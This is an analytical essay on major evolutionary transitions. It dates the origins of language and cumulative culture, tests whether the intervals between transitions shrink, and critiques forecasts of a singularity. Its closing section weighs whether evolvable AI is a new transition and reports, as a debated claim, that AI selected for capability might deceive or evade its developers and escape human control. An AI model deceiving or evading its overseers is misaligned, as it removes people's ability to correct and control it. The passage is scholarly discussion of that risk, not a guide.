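A child from any human population can learn any human language. Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, use the universality of language to set a latest date for when the capacity for language evolved. If it had evolved after the ancestors of living people split into separate populations, some populations today should lack language or communicate in a fundamentally different way. None does, so the capacity should be older than the first split.

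That split separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies that dated it. The median date was 136,000 years ago for the nine studies of whole genomes and 138,000 for the three of the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers. It was 110,000 for the three studies of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. They estimated that the split happened 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000 years.

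Miyagawa told MIT News that "all languages are related". Linguists cannot trace family relationships between languages anywhere near that far back, but the argument depends only on a shared capacity for language.

A more serious problem is that early human populations kept interbreeding after they split, so a very useful genetic variant could have arisen later in one population and spread to the others. But it would have had to reach every population and replace the older variants so thoroughly that no difference in language ability remained. The split is therefore good evidence that the capacity for language existed by about 135 ka, though it could be far older. The split doesn't show when people started to talk.

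### Symbols and the case for a sudden change

Archaeologists have often looked for evidence of language in objects that seem to carry meaning. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people engraved regular patterns on ochre about 77,000 years ago. Others engraved ostrich eggshells or wore pierced shells. Miyagawa and colleagues accept that Neanderthals and other extinct humans occasionally did similar things, but find that such behaviour became routine only in *Homo sapiens*, after about 100,000 years ago. They suggest that language triggered the change.

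Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky also restrict language to *Homo sapiens*, and they think its central feature, an operation called Merge, appeared suddenly. Merge joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. For example, "red" and "apples" make "red apples", which joins with "eat" to make "eat red apples", and so on without limit. They argue that Merge has no partial form, so it could not have evolved gradually. If they are right, modern syntax is probably no older than the species, whose distinctive anatomy had appeared by about 230 ka.

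*Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes a difficulty with such proposals: language is useful once everyone has it, but this doesn't explain why it would first arise. Riny Huybregts, following Chomsky, proposes that language began as a private system for thought and that people only later used it to communicate. This would give the first person with Merge an advantage, but private thought leaves no traces that could confirm the proposal. Even if Merge was all or nothing, language could still have developed gradually. For example, people might have needed better memories before they could build long sentences, and they could have used words without Merge for a long time.

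Symbolic objects are a poor guide to when the capacity for language evolved. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, cite research on present-day African foragers, who have modern language but may leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. They also cite a study which concluded that the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45 ka was real and not just a result of better preservation. By then, populations that all had the capacity for language had been separate for some 90,000 years, so something other than a new capacity must have contributed to the increase. The same reasoning weakens the idea that language triggered the behaviour of 100 ka, since the capacity was at least 35,000 years old by then.

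### Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*

Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson argue that language was not unique to the lineage that produced *Homo sapiens*. If Neanderthals and modern humans both inherited it from their common ancestor, it existed before the two lineages separated, perhaps around 600 ka. Genetics offers some support. Damage to the gene *FOXP2* impairs speech in living people, and Neanderthals had the same version of its protein as modern humans. This removes one possible barrier to Neanderthal speech, but it does not show that they spoke, let alone had modern syntax, because many genes affect language and *FOXP2* has other functions.

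Skulls suggest that language may have started even earlier. Broca's area, which is important for producing speech, is in the brain's frontal lobe. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), the frontal lobe became more human-like in form in *Homo erectus* after 1.7 Ma, and features like those of modern humans appeared in the Middle Pleistocene, between about 770 and 130 ka.

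Key connects these changes to toolmaking. The Acheulean tradition, known for its handaxes, began about 1.75 Ma and required longer training than earlier toolmaking. In experiments, people learned to make stone tools better when someone taught them, especially when the teacher spoke. Brain scans show that making Acheulean tools activates regions linked to language. Key raises the possibility that *Homo erectus* needed language to develop the Acheulean, while a neighbouring species, *Paranthropus boisei*, made simpler tools without it.

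The experiments show that speech would have been useful to early toolmakers, but they don't show that those toolmakers could speak. The volunteers already spoke, so they may have learned in ways that *Homo erectus* could not, and gestures might have been enough for learning to make its tools. Brain regions can also serve toolmaking first and take on language later.

### Cumulative culture in other animals

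Many animals learn from one another, and Colagè and d'Errico list examples among primates, whales, fish, songbirds and insects, including ways of finding food, migration routes and local dialects. Culture in this broad sense is much older than humans. Culture is cumulative only if learners also build on what they copy until the result exceeds what any of them could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, because each improvement survives long enough for someone to add another.

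The evidence that other animals have cumulative culture is weak. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a review of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows that found the evidence inconclusive. To show accumulation, researchers have to rule out that each animal could have worked out the behaviour for itself, which is difficult in the wild.

Experiments can test what animals can invent without being taught. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and Archer (2021), in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, found that untrained chimpanzees did not produce or use sharp flakes. This fits the idea that flaking evolved in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage about 7 million years ago. But early hominins (members of the human lineage) had different hands and brains from chimpanzees and might have invented flaking individually, so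 the finding doesn't make the oldest flaked tools evidence of cumulative culture.

### The complexity of stone tools

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, looked for when tools became too complex for one person to invent. ScienceAlert reports that they analysed 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites and counted the steps in each. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, Paige compares these to the steps in a recipe. A 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took only three steps.

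The researchers needed a baseline for how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that they used the tools of other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people made stone tools, and random flaking. These took one to six steps.

| Age of the tools | Steps in the toolmaking sequence |
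|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 Ma | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 Ma to 600 ka | 4 to 7 |
| After 600 ka | 5 to 18 |

Only the tools made after about 600 ka were significantly more complex than the baseline. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, so the ability to accumulate toolmaking knowledge may go back to the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans.

Long sequences are harder to pass on because a learner has more chances to go wrong. Suppose that a learner gets each step right with probability p, and that each expert has m learners. A technique with s steps can survive only if

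mpˢ ≥ 1.

When p is 0.9, an expert needs two learners to keep a six-step technique going, but seven for an 18-step technique. If better teaching raises p to 0.97, two learners are enough even for 18 steps. These numbers are only illustrative, since real learners can correct some of their mistakes through practice, but they show why complexity might increase after communication improves.

The date of 600 ka is best treated as the latest date for the start of cumulative culture. The inexperienced people in the experiments had modern brains and had grown up surrounded by tools, so they may have managed more steps than an early hominin could have invented alone. If the true limit was four steps instead of six, the longer sequences made between 1.8 Ma and 600 ka would be evidence of cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault also acknowledge that earlier hominins might have accumulated social or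 foraging knowledge that left no archaeological trace. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi, who was not involved in the study, made a similar point to Scientific American about ropes, nets and wooden structures.

Counting steps can also miss cumulative culture, which the review of animal culture defined as an increase in the complexity or the efficiency of a behaviour. Removing a needless step from a technique makes it more efficient, but the lower count makes it look simpler.

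A long-lasting tradition is not enough to show accumulation either. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record of early flaked tools long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge. Hominins may have passed it on without interruption for over a million years, but they added few steps to the toolmaking in that time.

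Other researchers arrive at similar dates from different evidence. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest cumulative culture between about 750 and 125 ka, based on late Acheulean tools that people today struggle to learn to make just by watching. Some of these tools combined several parts, for example a stone point glued to a shaft.

Colagè and d'Errico tried to connect such skills to language. With advice from specialists, they judged the simplest form of teaching that could pass on each of 103 cultural traits from the past 3.3 million years. The options ranged from watching at a distance to explaining a task without performing it. They concluded that people could explain things openly by at least 600 ka, perhaps with a mixture of gestures and speech, and that the crucial period for modern language was 200 to 100 ka. By their dates, this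 period includes the first ornaments, formal burials, tools assembled from several parts, and sea crossings to land out of sight.

The main weakness is that the scores are judgments about how hard a skill is to teach, made by people who have always had language. A community with very patient teachers might have needed less speech than the scores imply. The study is better evidence for gradual development than for any particular date.

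### Whether human groups became individuals

Language clearly meets the information criterion for a major transition. Researchers dispute whether human groups also went through a transition in individuality. According to *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, human cooperation has at least some of the features of such a transition: people obtain food together, share risks, help raise one another's children and specialise in different roles.

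Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture is driving a transition in both inheritance and individuality. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (2023), by Waring and colleagues, develops the argument by describing a feedback between culture and the strength of groups. For example, a village that adopts a fair rule for sharing water may harvest more, grow, and support people who maintain the canals and refine the rule. Less successful villages shrink or copy the rule. Over time, people get more of the information they need to survive from their group's culture and less from their genes.

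Culture can take over in this way partly because it changes quickly. If a genetic variant gives its carriers an advantage s in reproduction, the number of generations it takes to spread from 1% to 99% of a population is roughly

(2/s) ln 99.

With an advantage of 1%, that is about 920 generations, or 23,000 years. People can adopt a new rule within a single generation.

This is a good argument that inheritance has changed, but it does not establish a new kind of individual. A person can leave one group, join another and have children there, whereas a liver cell cannot join another body. Groups also borrow customs from one another, so a successful custom can spread even if the group that invented it never produces new groups. Szathmáry compares this to bacteria exchanging genes. He thinks a preference for one's own group can keep cultures distinct enough for selection between them, even though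 the groups are short-lived.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tested the idea against 12,000 years of archaeology and history using three criteria: group size, division of labour, and whether members can live apart from the group. The largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and people became almost completely dependent on their societies from the time of the Mesopotamian city-states.

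None of these criteria measures whether groups reproduce, as organisms must for natural selection to act on them. Growth in group size may even weaken selection between groups, because it leaves fewer groups to compete. Eight billion people could form 16 million groups of 500, but only eight groups of a billion. Carmel's evidence shows that people have become more dependent on one another, but not whether societies have become individuals or are just places where people specialise and trade.

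*Evolution and sustainability* cites supporters who describe human evolution as a partial or ongoing transition in both inheritance and individuality. An unfinished transition has a start date but no end date, so when comparing intervals it is safer to date language as a change in inheritance and leave human societies off the list of transitions in individuality.

### The range of dates

The evidence gives a sequence of dates for different stages:

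| Evidence | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the frontal lobe in *Homo erectus* | Brain features that may have helped speech | After 1.7 Ma |
| Complex stone tools | Cumulative culture | By about 600 ka |
| Traits shared with Neanderthals | Some capacity for speech, if inherited from a common ancestor | Perhaps 600 ka or earlier |
| Skills that seem to need detailed explanation | Use of modern language | 200 to 100 ka |
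| First split among living populations | Capacity for modern language | By about 135 ka |
| Routine use of symbols | Widespread symbolic customs | After about 100 ka |

The start of cumulative culture can defensibly be dated anywhere from 1.8 Ma to 600 ka, though the evidence is much stronger at the recent end. The capacity for modern language probably evolved between about 600 and 135 ka. Simpler forms of language could be over a million years older, and later stages of language use may be more recent.

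These uncertainties hardly affect the interval between the origin of language and the previous transition in human ancestry, the origin of animals. If animals originated 600 million years ago and language 135,000 years ago, the interval is 599.9 million years. If language is ten times as old, the interval is 598.7 million years, which is 0.2% shorter. The uncertainty about when animals originated, between roughly 830 and 600 million years ago, is nearly 200 times larger than that change. The date of language would matter much more if Szathmáry's three stages were listed separately, because the error could then be as long as the intervals between entries.

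## Whether the dated intervals get shorter

On the simplest list of transitions, each interval is shorter than the one before, but most longer lists do not show this pattern. LUCA, the last common ancestor of all known cells, lived about 4.2 billion years ago (Ga). It already had compartments, chromosomes and the genetic code, so its date can mark the end of the first three transitions. Eukaryotic cells follow at 1.8 Ga, the date of their last common ancestor (LECA), then animals at 0.7 Ga, eusocial insects at 0.15 Ga, and language 200,000 years ago. The intervals are 2.4, 1.1, 0.55 and 0.15 billion years.

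### The intervals on each list

The table gives the intervals in billions of years, oldest first. It assumes that oxygen-producing photosynthesis began by 2.95 Ga, that plastids existed by 1.05 Ga, the age of the oldest known red algae, and that nerves evolved between the first animals and the Cambrian explosion.

| List | Intervals | Does each get shorter? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest list | 2.4, 1.1, 0.55, 0.15 | Yes |
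| Simplest list, human ancestry only | 2.4, 1.1, 0.7 | Yes |
| Simplest list, with the first multicellular eukaryotes instead of animals | 2.4, 0.2, 1.5, 0.15 | No |
| Original (1995) | Two adding up to less than 0.2, then 2.4, about 0 (sex), 1.1, 0.55, 0.15 | No |
| Revised (2015) | Under 0.2, 2.4, up to 0.75 (plastids), at least 0.35, 0.55, 0.15 | No |
| Individuality only | Under 0.2, 2.4, up to 0.75 (plastids), at least 0.35, 0.55 | No |
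| Extended | Under 0.2, 1.25 (photosynthesis), 1.15, up to 0.75 (plastids), at least 0.35, under 0.2 (nerves), 0.4 to 0.55, 0.15 | No |

The last four lists start with short intervals because the transitions before LUCA happened within about 200 million years after the first known water. The next interval is much longer, so the intervals get longer before they get shorter.

Adding plastids also breaks the pattern of shrinking intervals. They arose between eukaryotic cells and animals, so they divide that interval of 1.1 billion years in two. For the intervals to keep shrinking, both parts would have to be longer than the next interval of 0.55 billion years, which is impossible because they add up to only 1.1 billion. Changing another date can restore the pattern. If animals are dated to 0.6 Ga, for example, any date for plastids between 1.2 and 1.05 Ga would work.

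Without eusocial insects, which are not human ancestors, each interval is still shorter than the last, but only three intervals remain. Dating multicellularity to the earliest multicellular eukaryotes, at about 1.6 Ga, breaks this pattern because a very short interval then comes before a very long one.

The intervals don't shrink steadily in lists that other researchers dated for their own purposes, either. McCabe and Lucas dated seven of the 1995 transitions, and the intervals between them are 0.2, 0.1, 1.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 1.2 billion years. Carter's later steps are about 0.8 billion years apart on average, and the intervals between them don't shrink steadily with either of his dates for eukaryotes.

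### How often chance would produce the order

If every ordering of the intervals is equally likely, four intervals will run from longest to shortest by chance one time in 24 (4.2%), and three will do so one time in six (17%).

A test of this kind needs a second number, which is how often the order would appear if evolution really did accelerate. Suppose that each expected wait is 0.4 times the one before, which is about the average ratio on the simplest list, and that actual waits vary randomly around the expected ones as they do for radioactive decay. If λ₁ to λ₄ are the rates at which the four transitions happen once they become possible, the chance that all four intervals shrink is

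λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · λ₃/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) · λ₄/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄).

With strong acceleration, the second interval has a 71% chance of being shorter than the first, the third has a 64% chance of being the shortest of the first three, and the fourth has a 62% chance of being the shortest of all four. Multiplying these gives a 28% chance that each interval is shorter than the one before, so even strong acceleration would usually fail to produce this order.

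The order is about seven times as likely under this acceleration as under no trend. That would be moderate evidence for acceleration if someone had chosen the list before looking at the dates. For human ancestry alone, the order has a 46% chance under acceleration and a 17% chance under no trend, a ratio of less than three.

The choice of list weakens this evidence. If someone could pick from ten unrelated lists of four intervals each, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one list had each interval shorter than the one before, purely by chance. Real lists overlap, which lowers that figure, but authors also choose between several possible dates for each event, which raises it.

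### Whether to count the time before LUCA

The simplest list begins at LUCA, so it omits the short interval between the first known water and the end of the first three transitions. There is little reason to omit this interval, because the 1995 list has more events in it than in any other period of the same length.

Engineers have developed tests for whether intervals are getting shorter, which they use to tell whether a machine that breaks down repeatedly is wearing out. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, a review of such methods, describes a rank test by the statistician Henry Mann. One version counts the pairs of intervals in which the earlier is longer than the later. With the wait before LUCA included, the simplest list has intervals of 0.2, 2.4, 1.1, 0.55 and 0.15 billion years. The earlier interval is longer in seven of the ten pairs. Of the 120 possible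 orders, 29 have seven or more such pairs, so a random order would give a result at least this strong 24% of the time.

The Laplace test, which *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) also covers, uses the dates themselves. If events happen at a constant rate over a period τ, their average date should be close to τ/2. The test measures how far the average t̄ of n dates is from this midpoint:

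z = (t̄ − τ/2)/(τ/√(12n)).

Language has to mark the end of the period and be left out of the average, because nobody could have drawn up the list before language existed. The usual approximation for z is unreliable for samples this small, so the chances in this table come from the exact distribution of random dates.

| Events before language | Start of the period | Average date after the start | Midpoint | Chance of an average this late |
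|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells, animals, eusociality | LUCA, 4.2 Ga | 3.3 billion years | 2.1 | 4% |
| LUCA, eukaryotic cells, animals, eusociality | First known water, 4.4 Ga | 2.7 billion years | 2.2 | 23% |
| LUCA, eukaryotic cells, animals | First known water, 4.4 Ga | 2.2 billion years | 2.2 | 52% |

The evidence for acceleration almost disappears when the period starts with the first water, and disappears completely when eusociality is also left out. If the three transitions before LUCA count separately and are evenly spaced over their 200 million years, the average date of the transitions in human ancestry falls to 1.3 billion years after the start. The transitions on that list appear to slow down, since chance would produce an average that early only about 7% of the time.

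### Errors in the dates

Every scientist surveyed for the timeline in Quanta Magazine's *Life's Big Leaps* stressed that the dates are approximate and provisional. An error in one date changes two intervals in opposite directions. For example, if the date for the origin of eukaryotic cells changes from 1.8 to 2.2 Ga, the interval before it shrinks from 2.4 to 2.0 billion years and the interval after it grows from 1.1 to 1.5 billion. The second interval is then 75% as long as the first instead of 46%.

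On the simplest list, the intervals still get shorter for any combination of dates within the usual margins of error, which are 4.33 to 4.09 Ga for LUCA, 2.2 to 1.67 Ga for eukaryotic cells, and 0.83 to 0.6 Ga for animals. The pattern fails if eukaryotes date from the separation of their archaeal ancestors at about 2.9 Ga, because the second interval is then longer than the first. It also fails if LECA lived after about 1.25 Ga and animals appeared at 0.7 Ga. The choice of which stage of a transition to date therefore matters more than the error in dating that stage.

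### A test of even spacing

The same dates can test the hard-steps view, in which the steps towards humans behave like random dates within the time the Earth stays habitable. If the Earth was habitable from 4.4 Ga and has another billion years left, the total is 5.4 billion years and the first 5% lasts 270 million. All three transitions before LUCA fit into it. With seven hard steps, the chance that at least three fall in the first 5% is

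1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 · 0.05 · 0.95⁶ + 21 · 0.05² · 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.4%.

The terms in brackets are the chances that none, one or two of the steps fall there. Seven ordinary hard steps are therefore very unlikely if LUCA is as old as molecular clocks suggest. If LUCA lived only 3.7 billion years ago, the time available for the three transitions was 13% of the habitable time, and the chance that at least three steps fall there rises to about 5%.

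Four steps fit much better. Suppose the first step covers everything up to LUCA, and the other three are eukaryotic cells, animals and language. Hanson noted that the time remaining after the last step also counts as an interval, so there are five to compare. The table lists them in order of length, beside the average lengths that four random dates would produce.

| Rank | Expected interval, in billions of years | Actual interval |
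|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.22 | 0.2 (first water to LUCA) |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.7 (animals to language) |
| Third | 0.85 | 1.0 (time remaining) |
| Fourth | 1.39 | 1.1 (eukaryotic cells to animals) |
| Longest | 2.47 | 2.4 (LUCA to eukaryotic cells) |

The agreement is very close, even though three of these intervals also appear in the list for human ancestry, where they shrink steadily. The dates fit random timing at least as well as they fit acceleration. They do not show that the four steps were hard, since other histories could produce similar intervals, and the origin of life may have been easy.

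Environmental delays could change both tests. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, treats some steps as the start of slow changes in the whole planet, during which the next step could not happen. He estimates about 0.5 billion years between the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen, and at least a billion between the origin of eukaryotes and the changes that made way for large animals. If Δ is the total delay, T the habitable time and n the number of hard steps, the last step comes on average at

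(nT + Δ)/(n + 1).

This follows from subtracting the delays from the available time, spreading the steps over what remains, and adding the delays back. With a delay of 1.5 billion years and humans appearing four-fifths of the way through the habitable time, the best estimate of the number of steps falls from four to between two and three.

Removing these delays from the list for human ancestry leaves waits of about 1.9, 0.1 and 0.7 billion years, which no longer get steadily shorter. The adjustment is rough, because conditions during the boring billion probably slowed the evolution of animals without preventing it. But it shows that the shrinking intervals on this list could come from delays of different lengths.

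### Extending the pattern into the future

If the intervals on the simplest list really are shrinking and continue to shrink at the same average rate, the next transition would be far in the future. The last interval is 0.0625 times as long as the first, so the average ratio r of each interval to the one before is the cube root of 0.0625, or 0.40. The latest interval, g, is 150 million years, so the next transition would come 0.40 × 150 million = 60 million years after language. All later transitions would come within g·r/(1 − r), or about 100 million years, after language.

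If eusociality is left out, the average ratio is 0.54 and the latest interval is 700 million years. The next transition is then almost 400 million years away, and the limit is about 800 million years away, close to the time when the Earth stops being habitable.

For the limit on the simplest list to fall today, 200,000 years after language, each interval would have to be about 750 times shorter than the one before. The largest reduction on the list is the last, where the interval is 3.7 times shorter.

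A near date is possible only if the list includes cultural events after language. Kurzweil's sequence includes farming, writing and computers, none of which is on the 1995 or 2015 list. If we date farming to 12,000 years ago, writing to 5,000, printing in Europe to 575 and electronic computers to 80, the same calculation gives these results.

| Events added to the simplest list | Latest interval | Average ratio | Limit |
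|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 million years | 0.40 | 100 million years from now |
| Farming | 188,000 years | 0.09 | 7,500 years from now |
| Farming, writing | 7,000 years | 0.08 | 4,400 years ago |
| Farming, writing, computers | 4,920 years | 0.11 | 550 years from now |
| Farming, writing, printing, computers | 495 years | 0.11 | 20 years ago |

Adding a single event moves the limit from 100 million years away to within a few thousand years of the present. Adding more events moves it back and forth, and two of the resulting dates have already passed without a singularity. This happens because the limit always comes soon after the last event if the latest interval is short. With a ratio of about 0.1, the remaining time is only about a ninth of that interval, so the biological transitions have almost no effect on the date.

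The intervals between the biological transitions give no reason to expect change on a timescale shorter than tens of millions of years. This is a serious problem for singularity sequences that rely on the history of life for support. There may still be good reasons to expect rapid technological change, but they would have to come from the recent past.

Even the distant limits depend on the choice of curve. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its engineering handbook that two common statistical models can fit a small set of failure times equally well and yet predict failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude under other conditions. The intervals for human ancestry, which are 2.4, 1.1 and 0.7 billion years, also fit two patterns about equally well. A constant ratio of 0.54 gives 2.4, 1.3 and 0.7, and dividing 2.4 billion years by each interval's place in the series gives 2.4, 1.2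 and 0.8. The constant ratio implies a limit 800 million years from now, but the second pattern has no limit.

Extending a pattern backwards is no safer than extending it forwards. McCabe and Lucas fitted a straight line to the last five of their seven transitions. Extended back, the line put the origin of life about 5.6 billion years ago, roughly a billion years before the Earth existed. They took this as a hint that life began elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the early transitions were faster than the later ones.

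### What a small sample can support

With only three intervals, the order test cannot give a result below 17%, however strongly evolution accelerated. With four, the lowest possible result is 4.2%, just under the usual 5% threshold. Researchers who study the power of trend tests work with far more data than the Earth's single history of fewer than ten events. For example, the simulations in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (2018) include cases with 5 and 25 separate processes, each with about 20 expected events.

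The Laplace test also makes too strong an assumption, that events without a trend happen at random at a constant average rate. According to the review of repairable systems, it can mistake a run of very long intervals for a trend. This could matter here, because one interval on the simplest list takes up more than half of the total time. The Lewis–Robinson test modifies the Laplace test to correct for the variability of the intervals, dividing the Laplace result by the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. That ratio is 0.93 for the four intervals, so the correction changes little, but four intervals are too few to estimate variability well.

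A more reliable procedure would have four parts:

- Fix the rule for choosing events, and the stage of each transition to date, before calculating any intervals, and keep spacing out of the rule.
- Compare the observed order with every possible order of the same intervals, because this requires no assumption about how waiting times vary.
- Draw each date at random from its range many times and repeat the test on each set of dates. This keeps the connection between neighbouring intervals, which an error margin on each interval would lose.
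- Report the result for every reasonable list, including those that start before LUCA.

No procedure can fully determine what causes an apparent trend. In one of the review's examples, the statistician Frank Proschan studied air conditioner failures on 17 aircraft. He found no significant trend on any one aircraft, but some units failed more often than others. Pooling these different constant rates made the chance of failure appear to fall as time passed since the last repair, because the units still running after a long time were mostly the ones that rarely failed.

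Transitions can differ in the same way. Language may have come sooner after animals than animals did after eukaryotic cells because earlier transitions helped it along, or because it was easier to begin with. The review notes that data from a single process cannot really separate such differences from the effects of past events. Supporters of acceleration need the first explanation, but shrinking intervals fit the second equally well.

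Observer selection provides a third explanation. In Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's catastrophe model, where the risk triples with each of the last three steps, frequent catastrophes should make each of those waits about a third as long as the one before. That is close to the average ratio of 0.40 on the simplest list. They suggest that this could account for the sense of acceleration over the past 500 million years, and mention the Cambrian explosion, land plants, land vertebrates, larger brains and language. They date these events to about 550, 520, 350, 10 and 1 million years ago. The intervals between them are about 30, 170, 340 and 9 million years, so they lengthen twice before the last one shortens.

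Other histories of life would help to separate these explanations. The closest available substitute is to compare lineages that evolved complex bodies independently, such as animals, land plants, fungi and brown algae. If earlier transitions speed up later ones, lineages that gained a new way of transmitting information should reach their next transition sooner than similar lineages that did not. These comparisons would cover only the time since the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), because all complex multicellular organisms share their history before it.

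## Whether digital technology and AI are the next transition

Language is the last transition on the 1995 list, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed in their popular 1999 book, *The Origins of Life*, that the electronic storage of information may be another. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp compared digital and biological information in 2016 with a similar question in mind. In more recent proposals, AI could evolve as a separate population or combine with humans into a new kind of individual. A transition today would come about 200,000 years after language, an interval about 750 times shorter than the last interval on the simplest list.

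### Storage, copying and evolution

It is easy to compare digital and genetic information by amount. Each position in a DNA sequence can hold any of four letters, so it stores two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, which comes to

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2/8 ≈ 775 million bytes,

or slightly more than a compact disc holds. But a large amount of stored information doesn't make a transition. Security footage that nobody watches takes up a great deal of digital storage and has no effect on what anyone inherits.

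Copying comes closer to the 1995 definition, because information must be copied to be inherited. Computers copy text, pictures and programs almost without error. But much of this material is language, which people could already store outside their heads through writing and printing, so electronic storage may be a late phase of the transition to language rather than a separate one. Software is a stronger candidate for a separate transition than digitised novels are, because a computer can run a program that no person ever reads.

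Evolution by selection requires heritable differences between copies. If a billion people download the same file, it has multiplied a billion times without evolving. Digital copies, unlike those of the early replicators, contain too few errors for selection to work on, so new variants of software have to come from another source. Until recently, programmers wrote nearly all of them.

Rob Brooks argues in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that AI models already meet a minimal definition of evolution, as languages and technologies do. Developers copy the models, their parameters and training data vary, and some versions perform well enough that people reuse and refine them.

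*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition. The paper recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. According to the paper, this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. That condition is too strict for an inheritance system, because language depends entirely on people and still evolves. It is more reasonable for a successor to humans, since people can end a lineage that relies on them for copying.

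### How AI could become evolvable

In April 2026, Szathmáry returned to the subject in *Evolvable AI*, a paper written with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The title refers to systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The inherited material could be a model's parameters, which are the numbers it acquires in training; its prompt, the written instructions that steer it; or an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a larger model behaves. Developers can also merge the parameters of several models, so a new model can have more than two parents.

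What evolves depends on who or what does the selecting. In the breeder scenario, people decide which variants are best and control which ones reproduce. This is an old technique in computing, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several recent uses. For example, researchers have improved prompts by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the results. In a project called AutoML-Zero, researchers evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and some of the central ideas of machine learning reappeared in them.

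In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal. Variants compete in an open environment, and any trait that helps them persist and spread becomes more common. The standard example is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some programs became parasites, which lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

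Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence or intention. But Ray gave his programs the ability to copy themselves at the start, so his results show what may happen once AI systems reproduce freely. They provide little evidence about how likely AI systems are to reach that point.

AI could also evolve faster than living things. A swimmer's children must learn to swim for themselves, but if an AI system learns a better way to repair software, its developers can save the change, and every later copy starts with it. This inheritance of acquired traits is often called Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that AI could improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation. Brooks writes that Müller and colleagues think a language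 model could predict which function it needs in order to spread and then find the code for it. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another species.

This is a stronger version of the argument that new inheritance systems speed up evolution, because the search no longer has to be blind. But people already use language to pass on what they have learned, so the inheritance of acquired traits does not by itself distinguish AI from the previous transition.

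### Why it might be a major transition

Müller and colleagues say that evolvable AI could change both the units of evolution and the material in which it happens, and they call the possible result "Life 2.0". According to The Brighter Side of News, they see early signs of this in three trends: AI systems are growing more complex, adapters and merges provide new forms of heredity, and teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) are beginning to work as larger units.

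They also identify two thresholds that AI has not crossed. AI does not maintain itself, since people supply its electricity and repair its computers, and the rules for deploying it still limit its open-ended evolution.

Brooks replies that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. This reply is convincing, especially for the teams of agents. A liver cell cannot survive on its own outside a body, but agents that divide labour in a team can still be taken out by a developer and run or copied alone. Such a team would come closer to a new individual if its members could work and multiply only together, and if whole teams competed with each other.

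### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close AI is to evolving like a wild population. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that AI evolves under human selection, as dogs and crops did, because AI companies, customers and regulators all favour helpful, obedient systems. He had made an earlier version of this argument with Simon Friederich, and he published a shorter version of the paper in July 2026 as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*.

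His main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The machine takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming tasks. Agents that do well are more likely to become parents. Their offspring can be better at writing code, and therefore at improving their own successors. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

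Müller and colleagues think domestication is a poor guide to AI. Farmers selected cattle for milk and wheat for grain, and neither trait helped the organism escape the farm. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it deceive or evade them. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. His example shows that a program can become very good at one task without developing a drive to escape. The comparison is less reassuring about agents that can write code and use other computers, because a chess program can only choose moves.

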